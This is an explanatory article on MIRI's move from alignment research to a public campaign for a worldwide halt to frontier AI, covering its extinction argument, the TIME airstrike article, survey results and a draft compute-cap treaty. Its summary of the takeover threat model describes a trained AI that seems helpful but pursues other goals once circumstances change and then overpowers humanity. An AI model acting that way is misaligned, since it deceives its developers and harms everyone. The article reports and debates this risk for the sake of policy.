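# MIRI's 2024 communications strategy: plain speech about extinction and the call to halt frontier AI

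## What MIRI was, and why it had said little to the public

The 2024 communications strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, was a plan to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. MIRI believed that AI smarter than people would kill everyone unless its makers learned to control its aims. It planned to say this to policymakers and the public without softening the danger or its call for a shutdown.

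The debate over the plan uses some specialised terms. The Overton window is the range of policies that a person can propose in public at a given time without listeners dismissing them as extreme. In 2024, a rule requiring AI companies to report their safety tests fell inside it, while a worldwide ban on training stronger models fell well outside. A theory of change is the chain of causes and effects by which an organisation expects its work to achieve its goal. For instance, a charity that publishes hospital death rates expects patients to avoid the worst hospitals and those hospitals to improve in order to win them back. A halt is an enforced international stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, lasting until people can develop it safely. One way to enforce it would be a treaty with inspectors in every large data centre. MIRI's fallback request was an "off switch", the means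 to stop development later. Inside-game advocacy means seeking safety through access, compromise and credibility within companies, agencies and legislatures, while keeping requests inside the Overton window. For example, a lobbyist who privately wants a halt may ask a Senate committee for a reporting rule instead, because the rule might pass.

For most of its life MIRI did neither kind of politics. It did research, and it wrote for people who might do research.

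### From speeding up AI to aligning it

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim, nearly the reverse of its present one, was to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), Yudkowsky had begun his career in 1996 with a manifesto in which the interim meaning of life was getting to the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence takes off beyond ours. He assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. When he looked into how to ensure this, he decided he had been completely wrong. Around 2003, MIRI turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even once it is more capable than they are.

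Between about 2006 and 2012 MIRI mostly built communities, among them the "rationality community", whose members study how to reason and decide well. From 2013 its main work was the theory of rational agents. The usual mathematical model separates an agent from its environment, with a fixed channel between them for observations and actions. But a real AI would be part of the world it reasons about, might contain smaller agents, and might have no hypothesis that describes that world. MIRI's researchers tried to work out theories for such cases. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) highlights two late examples, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which derive the boundary between agent and environment instead of assuming it, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be false.

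In 2017 MIRI began a second research effort that involved more engineering. Companies train modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its outputs, and nobody can easily understand how the resulting system works. MIRI hoped to find other foundations for AI that would make its thinking transparent from the start. It kept most of this work unpublished by default.

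In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The slow pace was also a problem, because Soares thought that alignment research had a deadline and that a project moving too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually have succeeded. Some staff left and others stayed to rescue what they could. MIRI's leaders also remained quite pessimistic about most of the proposals made by others.

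MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, so it had the means to try something else. The possibilities it listed were all research, and did not include a public campaign. MIRI could house a wider range of research approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry ideas from the 2017 work forward in another form.

### The argument for extinction

MIRI's claim about extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all humans, depends on several steps, and a reader can disagree with any of them.

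The first is that AI will not stop at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times the computing power. MIRI therefore expects superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans at all mental tasks, soon after AI reaches human-level generality.

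MIRI next claims that such a system will have goals, by which it does not mean feelings. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the reasoning of Yudkowsky and Soares using the example of a chess engine. The engine protects its queen and lays traps because training has rewarded winning, and "wanting to win" is a fair description of how it plays. They argue that a more general system trained to succeed at long and difficult tasks will steer towards outcomes in the same way.

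Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing in which outcomes it should pursue. Nobody can tell from those numbers what its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction but produced humans who crave ice cream. An AI that was helpful throughout its training might likewise pursue something else once its circumstances change. If it were also far more capable than humanity, they argue, it would have little reason to keep people alive and would have the means to kill them.

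The last step in the argument is that humanity would get no second chance at aligning a dangerous AI. Engineers usually learn from failure. When a rocket explodes, they build a better one. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human science could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He used the history of neural networks to show why time matters. For decades most of them relied on the sigmoid, a fragile mathematical function, until researchers found that a much simpler one, which turns every negative number into zero, worked far better. He expects the first attempt at aligning a dangerous AI to depend on similarly fragile methods, and if it fails, he expects nobody to survive to find better ones.

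People disagree widely about how likely all this is. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Most people who work full-time on alignment give far lower odds, as one of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledged in 2022. Geoffrey Hinton, among the most cited scientists in the field, has offered 10% over twenty years as a reasonable figure for governments to use, but MIRI notes that in April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%. If one well-informed person can give both figures, nobody's estimate is likely to be firm.

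Kraus objects to several steps in the argument. Unlike evolution, AI companies have engineers who can pause the process, run tests and make changes. Kraus also argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would significantly hinder a hostile system. Finally, weaker AI systems might help researchers align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this last point that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell right solutions from wrong ones.

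The argument that AI would cause human extinction depends heavily on whether a clean break separates the AIs weak enough to study safely from the first one strong enough to kill everyone. If there is such a break, methods that worked before it may fail after it, and that failure is final. If capability rises smoothly, developers can learn from each generation's mistakes before building the next, and the argument is considerably weaker, even for a reader who accepts all its claims about AIs' goals. Kraus finds that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect the break. He still sees reason for concern, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

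### Why MIRI kept to technical readers

Given what MIRI believed, its reticence with the public made more sense than it may seem to now. It saw the danger as a technical problem and hoped for a technical solution, so the people worth talking to were those who might find one. The alternative, an international agreement to stop, looked so hard to obtain and enforce that until 2023 MIRI placed much more hope in alignment, even though the research had produced little.

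MIRI also feared doing harm. In the discussion under *Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team*, Gretta Duleba (2023), who became MIRI's communications manager that year, wrote that a "prevailing view at MIRI for a long time" was that talk of how powerful AI could become would only excite other people and make them go faster. Her account is second-hand, since she was passing on what colleagues had told her about the years before she came, but the worry was plausible. Yudkowsky himself had reacted that way in 1996, when he had thought about how powerful AI could become and wanted to hurry. The norm of keeping quiet also reached beyond the staff. One reader replied to Duleba that they had held back from helping with a popular book on AI safety, for fear of spreading the idea to the wrong people.

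Duleba also wrote that many people who knew the argument had not raised it with outsiders because they expected to be dismissed or misunderstood, thought it would be fruitless, or did not want to frighten anyone. She thought MIRI had drawn too much from its experience with people in the technology industry, who tended to be unmoved by the argument. MIRI was guessing how the general public would react from a rather unusual sample. In the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, she made the same observation about insiders generally, many of whom had kept largely silent for years or had talked only to one another.

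MIRI also had more ordinary reasons for saying little. It kept its main research secret, so it had little to announce, and Duleba conceded that it had not been good at explaining even the work it did publish. According to MIRI's *Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Rob Bensinger had done the communications work largely by himself since 2014.

MIRI still made some of its views public. Yudkowsky's essays were free for anyone to read, and a newspaper reported as early as 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. But little of what MIRI wrote would have made sense to a senator's aide, and it was not written for such readers. The case for discretion also depended on some people with money and talent not yet having noticed what AI might do. That case weakened once large companies were openly trying to build general AI, because silence then hid very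 little from those companies but still kept a good deal from everyone else.

### "Death with dignity"

After MIRI abandoned its 2017 research with nothing to replace it, its leaders grew openly despondent. In conversations that MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky called the situation incredibly grim and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022, he announced on the forum LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to die with slightly more dignity.

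Yudkowsky used "dignity" in a technical sense, measuring it by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds almost exactly one bit, though both figures round to zero. Raising it from 50% to 60% adds about 0.6 of a bit. On this scale, a person who thinks the cause nearly hopeless can still tell a better plan from a worse one and has a reason to prefer the better one.

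Read this way, the post was advice on how to keep working. Yudkowsky told readers not to pretend that some favourite scheme would succeed, lie to keep others calm, or do anything rash or unethical out of desperation. He added that he had tried for years to avoid panicking people and that it had not particularly helped. He now thought humanity would come closer to surviving if those who saw the danger could talk about it plainly. This is recognisably the plain speech of 2024, which meant stating one's full view of the danger and the remedy without softening either. In 2022, though, it was not part of a campaign and came with no request to any government.

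The date left many readers unsure whether Yudkowsky was joking, and the post ended with a teasing answer to that question. A colleague explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and that last answer were jokes and that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. Some people found the bluntness bracing, and one wrote that it had finally convinced them to work on alignment. Another said that it had brought them to tears.

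The best-known reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), by a reader posting as landfish, accepted the strategy but objected to the name, because "dying with dignity" made landfish think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. It proposed a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which unlikely draws could still win the game, the "outs", and plays to benefit if one comes up. Commenters pointed out that a card player knows what is in the deck and nobody working on AI does, so the new slogan might encourage people to stake everything on a bad plan. Landfish worried more about people who had stopped making plans at all, and reported that one leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after constantly hearing from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail. Landfish did not claim to know how common this was.

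Morale at MIRI was low. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer in those years, later wrote under Duleba's announcement that Soares, the chief executive, and Yudkowsky, the founder, "wear their despair on their sleeve", and that this had been rough for the organisation. Soares agreed, and said he had not seen many hopeful paths. In the same discussion another member of staff recalled that by late December 2022 a public conversation about stopping the development of general AI was already well under way, and that MIRI had joined the calls for a stop. It did so mostly on general principle, having no better idea than to share its long-standing views and hope that this helped somehow.

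## 2023 to January 2024: why MIRI turned from research to the public and governments

MIRI's hope that governments might act came mostly in 2023. Its staff had called for a stop in late 2022 but didn't expect much to come of it. Over the next year, AI advanced faster than some of them had predicted, which left less time for alignment research, and people outside the field took the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. In January 2024 MIRI published a Mission and Strategy Update that put policy and communications ahead of research.

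### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. MIRI's researchers already thought that general AI might be only a few years away, but some of them found these systems more impressive than they had expected. They now thought it more plausible that companies could build an AI capable of destroying the world with few or no new algorithmic ideas. If companies can do that mostly by buying more chips, a slow research programme probably doesn't have the decades it might have if progress depended on rare discoveries.

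Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll that autumn on when they expected general AI. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52. The answers show how little time MIRI thought it had, but they are weak evidence about when general AI will come, because people who join MIRI tend to be worried about AI already.

In October 2023 Duleba wrote, in the discussion under *Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team*, that ordinary people could now try GPT-4 themselves, so talk of general AI no longer felt like science fiction to them. Seven months of media appearances and polling had persuaded MIRI that the public was "far more receptive" than it had expected. Duleba wanted to end the old reluctance to frighten outsiders, writing, "I think it's time to freak them out."

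Those media appearances began in February 2023, when Yudkowsky gave an interview to Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. MIRI later listed the response among its pleasant surprises. A podcast's audience doesn't represent the public, and MIRI was judging only from the reactions that reached it. But the listeners had not come to hear about alignment, and MIRI had long assumed that such people would be indifferent.

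### The TIME article

In late March 2023, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it, and on 29 March he replied in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He thought a six-month pause was better than none, but he wrote that the signatories had understated the danger and asked for too little. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to GPT-4, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long.

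He also explained why the industry could not be relied on to stop by itself. Many researchers, he wrote, expected a catastrophe but said so mostly in private. They kept working because they believed that others would carry on if they resigned. This is a collective action problem, in which each person's choice makes sense given what the others are doing but the result is one nobody wants, so someone outside the industry would have to make everyone stop at once. Friends had told Yudkowsky that people hearing about the danger for the first time often replied that maybe nobody should build such an AI. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years, and thought that people who reacted so sensibly deserved to know how bad the situation was.

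His list of what survival would require went far beyond anything governments were discussing:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries;
- the closure of all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI;
- a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, which governments would lower over the years as better algorithms got more out of each chip;
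- a register of every GPU sold, and immediate agreements between countries so that the forbidden work did not simply move abroad.

He wanted to exempt AIs trained only to solve problems in biology, but was willing to drop the exemption if it complicated matters. If the United States went first, China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

The passage on enforcement drew the most attention. If intelligence services learned that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that diplomats should prioritize preventing extinction by AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange if that was what it took to prevent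 large training runs.

On Yudkowsky's premise that one large enough training run anywhere could kill everyone, a treaty protects nobody unless it also binds countries that refuse to sign. Many readers took him to be proposing nuclear strikes on data centres. In notes he added later, he said that he had meant conventional weapons, and that he would have written very clearly about the first use of nuclear weapons if he had meant that. The nuclear risk was that a country such as Russia might threaten to answer any conventional attack with nuclear weapons, in the mistaken belief that the allies would back down. He also defended mentioning force at all, arguing that politics rests on force and that brutal policies win support when their advocates use vague words to hide what those policies involve. His later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* put more weight on law, which he hoped would need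 little actual use of force. He wrote that people can avoid state force more easily than other violence because it comes from a few known sources whose rules they can learn.

The article reached far more people than anything MIRI had published on its own site. Harlan Stewart, who later joined MIRI's communications team, wrote in its newsletter that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and had "prompted some concerned questioning" at the White House. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), shows a more light-hearted exchange. On 30 March Peter Doocy of Fox News told Jean-Pierre that an expert from MIRI expected everyone on Earth to die unless AI development stopped indefinitely, and asked whether she would agree "that does not sound good". Jean-Pierre and the room laughed. She said five times that the government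 had a "comprehensive process", and thanked Doocy for the drama. The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", an American detained in Russia.

Within a day of publication, a reporter asked the president's spokeswoman about MIRI's central claim, which nobody had done in the previous twenty years. She gave no sign that the administration had considered it.

People who already worried about AI were divided. *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* drew 75 comments when it was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. One reader sent the article to four friends outside AI and the forum. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took seriously that experts believed it might, and favoured slowing down drastically. The second also wanted safeguards,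 but found the article overwrought and thought the argument was missing steps. Another commenter expected the article to fail, alienate people and lose the field its credibility. The same person later wrote that events had "blown up way more than I expected" and that more money for alignment now looked possible. One sign was that Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

The longest dispute was over the airstrikes. Some readers compared them to the response a country might expect if it openly violated the ban on biological weapons. Others pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Skeptics replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. One commenter thought the plan made sense for someone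 who put the chance of doom above 99%, as the commenter believed Yudkowsky did, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%.

That comment leaves out how much the plan would reduce the danger, which matters just as much. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% and an enforced moratorium would halve it. Someone who regards extinction as worse than nuclear war might accept a few percentage points of added nuclear risk for that ten-point reduction. If the moratorium would collapse anyway, accepting the added risk achieves nothing, even for someone who thinks extinction is almost certain. The case for airstrikes therefore depends on whether threatening them would keep a treaty in force, and Yudkowsky said little about that in his article.

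In October 2023 a reader asked Duleba what mistakes MIRI had made over the previous six months, and suggested that the airstrike phrase had been needlessly easy to mock. Duleba replied under *Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team* that MIRI had not foreseen how people would take the phrase, and would otherwise probably have worked on it more to make the meaning clear. "I'm comfortable calling that a mistake," she wrote. She had not yet worked at MIRI in March, but she had helped edit the draft and accepted a share of the blame. She was admitting a mistake only in the wording, and three months later MIRI's update still referred readers to the TIME article for the minimum Yudkowsky thought governments would have to do.

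### What the article did to its readers

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, tested the article within weeks. Its *AI X-risk in the News* covers seven news items and 350 adults in the United States, whom the group recruited in April 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Fifty people read or watched each item and answered the same questions before and after. They named and ranked three events that might cause human extinction in the next century, which showed whether they thought of AI and how high they placed it. They also estimated the chance of extinction and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

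Besides Yudkowsky's article, the items were a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a CNBC interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus, a piece from The Economist, an article and a video from Fox News, and a second TIME article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy. A companion report, Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI*, adds questions about a pause, including how likely people were to vote in a referendum on a pause.

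| Item | Became more aware of AI as an extinction risk | Rise in mean estimate of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0–10) | Rise in likelihood of voting (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 | not given |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | not given | about 4 | 1.3 | not given |
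| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Yudkowsky's article raised readers' estimates of the chance of extinction more than any other item and ranked near the top on the other measures. It also did better than the average item in the group's first study. *Paper Summary* reports that 500 Americans and Dutch people took part in that study's ten surveys, and that on average 40% became more aware and the estimated chance of extinction rose by 6.8 points. So the bluntest piece in the set does not seem to have put its readers off. The Fox News video has the same title as Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, a report on Doocy's exchange with Jean-Pierre. If the video showed that exchange, people who saw Yudkowsky's claim presented as something to laugh at became less concerned than people who read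 it in his own words, although fewer of the Fox viewers trusted the outlet to begin with.

With only fifty participants, a figure of 48% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the differences among the top four items mean nothing, and even the gap between TIME and Fox News could be chance. The participants answered the same questions twice in one sitting and could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. The Observatory measured only the immediate effect, though in its earlier study it cited other research in which about half of such effects persisted.

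The questions about a pause are limited evidence of support for MIRI's cause. The voting scale ran from "definitely not voting" to "certain to vote", so a reader who planned to vote against a pause would also have scored higher. The referendum would have been on a temporary pause in training systems more advanced than GPT-4, and nobody asked the readers of Yudkowsky's article about the indefinite worldwide shutdown it called for. Across all the items, the share who wanted laboratories to pause for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a moratorium if laboratories did not pause rose from 22% to 35%. Support for both was highest after the CNN and CNBC interviews, with 54% wanting laboratories to pause after each.

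Another difficulty in treating a paid survey as evidence about the public is that researchers pay participants to read the article, while anyone else can skip it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that messages about extinction work badly because people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. If that is right, MIRI could persuade everyone who finished the article and still fail to reach most of those who saw the headline. The article's week at the top of TIME's traffic suggests that many people at least clicked on it.

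Public awareness was growing too, though from a low level. Before reading anything, 6.9% of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named AI among three likely causes of extinction in December 2022, and 12.3% did so in April 2023. The group thought news coverage of ChatGPT might explain the rise. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the figure had about doubled again in a later round with 300 participants. MIRI had some part in this, but nobody can separate its effect from that of ChatGPT, which most of the participants had already heard of.

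### The extinction statement and the Senate forum

Until the spring of 2023, MIRI could think of itself as nearly alone in talking publicly about extinction. That changed when Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another eminent machine learning researcher, began to voice their fears. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did hundreds of AI scientists and public figures.

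MIRI took the statement as a sign that the Overton window had moved inside the field as well as among the public. Its arguments had often failed to persuade people in technology, and now some of the best-known people in technology were signing their names to the conclusion. The statement also made MIRI's claim much harder for a politician to dismiss than it had been two months earlier, when Jean-Pierre treated the idea as one man's drama.

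But the signatories agreed only on how important the danger was. The sentence contained no request, so a company head could sign it and start a larger training run the next day. People who thought it safest for a careful company to build superintelligence first could sign it as easily as people who wanted nobody to build it. The statement removed an obstacle for MIRI but provided little argument for a halt.

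Public opinion was less settled than the list of names, with quite a few people very worried and many others hardly worried at all. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a survey of American adults, puts the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI at about 15%, higher than the median of 5–10% in a survey of AI researchers. Yet the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would choose exactly zero. Politicians could have read these figures as a public mandate to pay attention to the risk, and perhaps to take some precautions.

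In December 2023, Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, was one of sixteen guests at a closed Senate meeting on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The meeting was one of the AI Insight Forums, a series on AI held by Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and the senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich. Schumer opened by asking each guest for their "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and senators and their staff took notes on the answers. Bourgon wrote that, at the start of the year, MIRI would not have predicted such interest.

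The forum cannot have changed MIRI's mind, since MIRI had announced in October that research was no longer its top priority. The ChatGPT launch and the response to the spring interviews and the TIME article came early enough to have influenced that decision. The forum confirmed it and illustrated how far the discussion had come in nine months. It also showed that at least some senators would hear MIRI's case without laughing, though asking for a number did not commit them to anything.

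### The January 2024 update

The Mission and Strategy Update, which Bourgon wrote and published on 4 January 2024, set MIRI three objectives. The first, policy, was to raise the probability that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless people. The second, communications, was to share MIRI's view of the situation with a broad audience, especially where talking openly about some part of it might make it normal for others to discuss. The third was research, including alignment research, although MIRI had grown more pessimistic that this would produce results unless policy gave it more time.

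Policy and communications would "likely" take priority over research. MIRI described its public work as "instrumental support" for its policy objective. By that standard, a widely read article mattered only if it made an agreement between governments more likely. If governments would not yet agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an off switch.

MIRI did not want the halt to be permanent. In a note to the update, it wrote that it would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, but that regulators might find it hard to tell when it had become safe to proceed. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all. They preferred to make humans smarter first, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and to leave alignment to those smarter humans. Others at MIRI varied in how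 hopeful they were about this approach. A commenter who welcomed the new strategy objected that such technology was many decades away, while dangerous AI might arrive within a few years. If the commenter, Yudkowsky and Soares were all correct, governments would have to maintain the halt for longer than most treaties on dangerous technology have so far existed.

MIRI wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but it put them first because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. The same kind of comparison had once favoured technical work. Then MIRI's hope in technical work fell, while the response of 2023 raised its hope in policy from a very low starting point, until policy seemed the better prospect. This reasoning did not require confidence that a halt would happen, and MIRI claimed none. It wrote that the situation looked "a little less bleak"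 than it had a year earlier.

MIRI's conclusion depends on which alternatives it has ruled out. A reader might still think that weaker AI systems can help to align stronger ones, or that companies will learn from smaller failures along the way, though MIRI has rejected both ideas. Such a reader could accept everything in the update about the public's new interest and still spend the next ten years on research. The argument is persuasive to people who have already given up on solving alignment in time, but much less so to others.

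The update also mostly compared the plans as wholes, though the plan most likely to succeed is not necessarily the one MIRI could help most. Suppose that a halt has a 2% chance of success and alignment research a 1% chance, and that MIRI's work could raise the first to 2.1% or the second to 1.3%. MIRI should then do research, even though the halt is the more likely way to survive. MIRI could have answered with what Bourgon had explained in October, that Yudkowsky and Soares had found no new line of research in which they had much hope. If so, another year of their research would have added very little, and even a small contribution to policy could have helped more.

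### From a friendly reception to a treaty

It is harder to judge how much MIRI should have concluded from its surprise. A result can beat expectations simply because they were too low, as MIRI's were. MIRI learned that the first step of a long campaign, getting people to listen, was easier than it had thought. It learned much less about the later steps, in which voters have to care about AI more than about their rent, legislators have to act against some of the richest companies in the world, and the United States and China have to trust each other's inspectors.

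In 2022 Yudkowsky had set a tougher test for anyone who put their faith in governments. In the comments under "Death with dignity", he told a reader who favoured policy to get a ban on gain-of-function research first, and only then move on to the much harder case of AI. Gain-of-function experiments, which can make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, bring in far less money than AI, and the 2020 pandemic had made the risk easy to understand. By January 2024 the world had no such ban, but MIRI's warmer view of policy did not depend on one. When a reader later brought up his old remarks, Yudkowsky replied that he was still no great optimist about policy and that "there is just nothing else left."

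MIRI's more careful reason for expecting some return was that, even if governments refused to limit large training runs now, early work could set precedents and lay foundations. It wrote that these could help when people became more alarmed, for instance after an AI disaster that fell short of killing everyone. On this view, the friendly reception matters because it lets MIRI show officials its proposals before they need them. This is a sensible way to prepare, but it means the strategy may depend on a disaster large enough to frighten governments and small enough to leave them able to act.

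The events of 2023 gave MIRI good reason to abandon its belief that speaking to the public was useless, but much weaker reason to think that a halt could be won. MIRI acknowledged this in the update, and it too found the odds discouraging.

### A research group in politics

Most of the comments under the update were warm, but several readers doubted that MIRI was the right organisation for the job. One asked how confident MIRI was that a group built for foundational research could make a difference in policy. Another, who admired the new strategy, said that MIRI had probably hired its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that politics would need quite different skills. One of MIRI's own people made a related case for research in a dissent included in the update's notes.

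The harshest criticism came from a commenter who thought the change was "probably a net negative". The commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would dissuade people from technical research. As evidence, the commenter said that the praise for the change seemed to come from people who had no power to bring about a halt but who might have helped solve the problem.

MIRI had granted part of this before anyone raised it under the update. In October 2023, Bourgon wrote under *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* that dealing directly with policymakers was "pretty far outside of our area of expertise". He was interested in exploring it, but was much less sure that it should be an important focus than he was about public communication. American law also limits how much a charity like MIRI may spend on influencing legislation, and staff salaries count towards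 the limit. MIRI therefore advised groups such as the Center for AI Policy, which was set up to lobby, and kept most of its own effort for the public. It had about $20 million in reserve, much of it from large gifts of cryptocurrency in 2021, so money was not the difficulty.

Duleba was more confident about communications. She wrote that the material MIRI needed to explain was "nowhere near the research frontier". Reporters often asked why people could not simply unplug a dangerous AI, which takes no research background to answer. MIRI had collected the couple of dozen most common questions, and nearly all of them were about as hard. This shows that former researchers could do the work, but it also means that plenty of other people could, and many of them would be better at it. MIRI's claim to a special role must therefore rest on something other than research experience, most plausibly its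 willingness to say what others would not. One reader told Duleba that until recently virtually nobody had been arguing in Washington that alignment was too hard for safety tests to be enough and that the world needed a moratorium.

The charge that MIRI would discourage researchers is harder to answer, because the damage would be careers that never started. MIRI continued to fund technical work, and its board gave Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon separate budgets for the research each thought most promising. But MIRI's opinion of the field probably mattered more than its grants to students choosing a career, and the oldest organisation in alignment research was now telling everyone that the research would almost certainly come too late. In 2022, landfish reported that bluntness had already left one leading researcher demotivated, though it had also brought at least one newcomer into the field.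 With only one anecdote on each side, nobody could say which effect was larger.

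## May 2024: the communications strategy and the chain of effects it relied on

Duleba published MIRI's communications strategy on 29 May 2024, nearly five months after Bourgon's update. Bourgon had written about raising the probability of a halt. MIRI now said more directly that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide "before it is too late". Duleba wrote that nothing less would stop smarter-than-human AI from destroying humanity.

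She added that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, not shift it. Campaigners who want to shift the window ask for something slightly beyond what politicians will consider, wait for people to get used to the idea, and then ask for a little more. Duleba distrusted this approach because policymakers build coalitions by trading concessions. She feared that these trades would reduce most laws meant to keep humanity alive to ineffective compromises.

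Compromise often works for spending but may not work for limits on AI. If one party wants to spend $10 billion on roads and another wants to spend nothing, $5 billion still builds some roads. But suppose that a dangerous AI system takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and that one side wants a ceiling of 10²⁴ while the other wants no ceiling. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would look like a compromise, yet companies could still legally build the dangerous system. This argument assumes a sharp break between safe and dangerous AI, which Kraus thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not justified. If the danger grows gradually with the size of the system, even a weak ceiling removes some of it.

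### What a halt would involve

The May post did not explain how a halt would work. MIRI's governance researchers supplied the details in November 2025 with a draft treaty of fifteen articles, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

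The draft limits the size of training runs, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they chose a quantity that inspectors can count. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

| Training run | Rule |
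|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Developers had passed the main ceiling well before the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Under the halt, people could keep using these models, including services such as ChatGPT, but developers could not improve them much. New models would be limited to slightly below the most advanced level of 2025.

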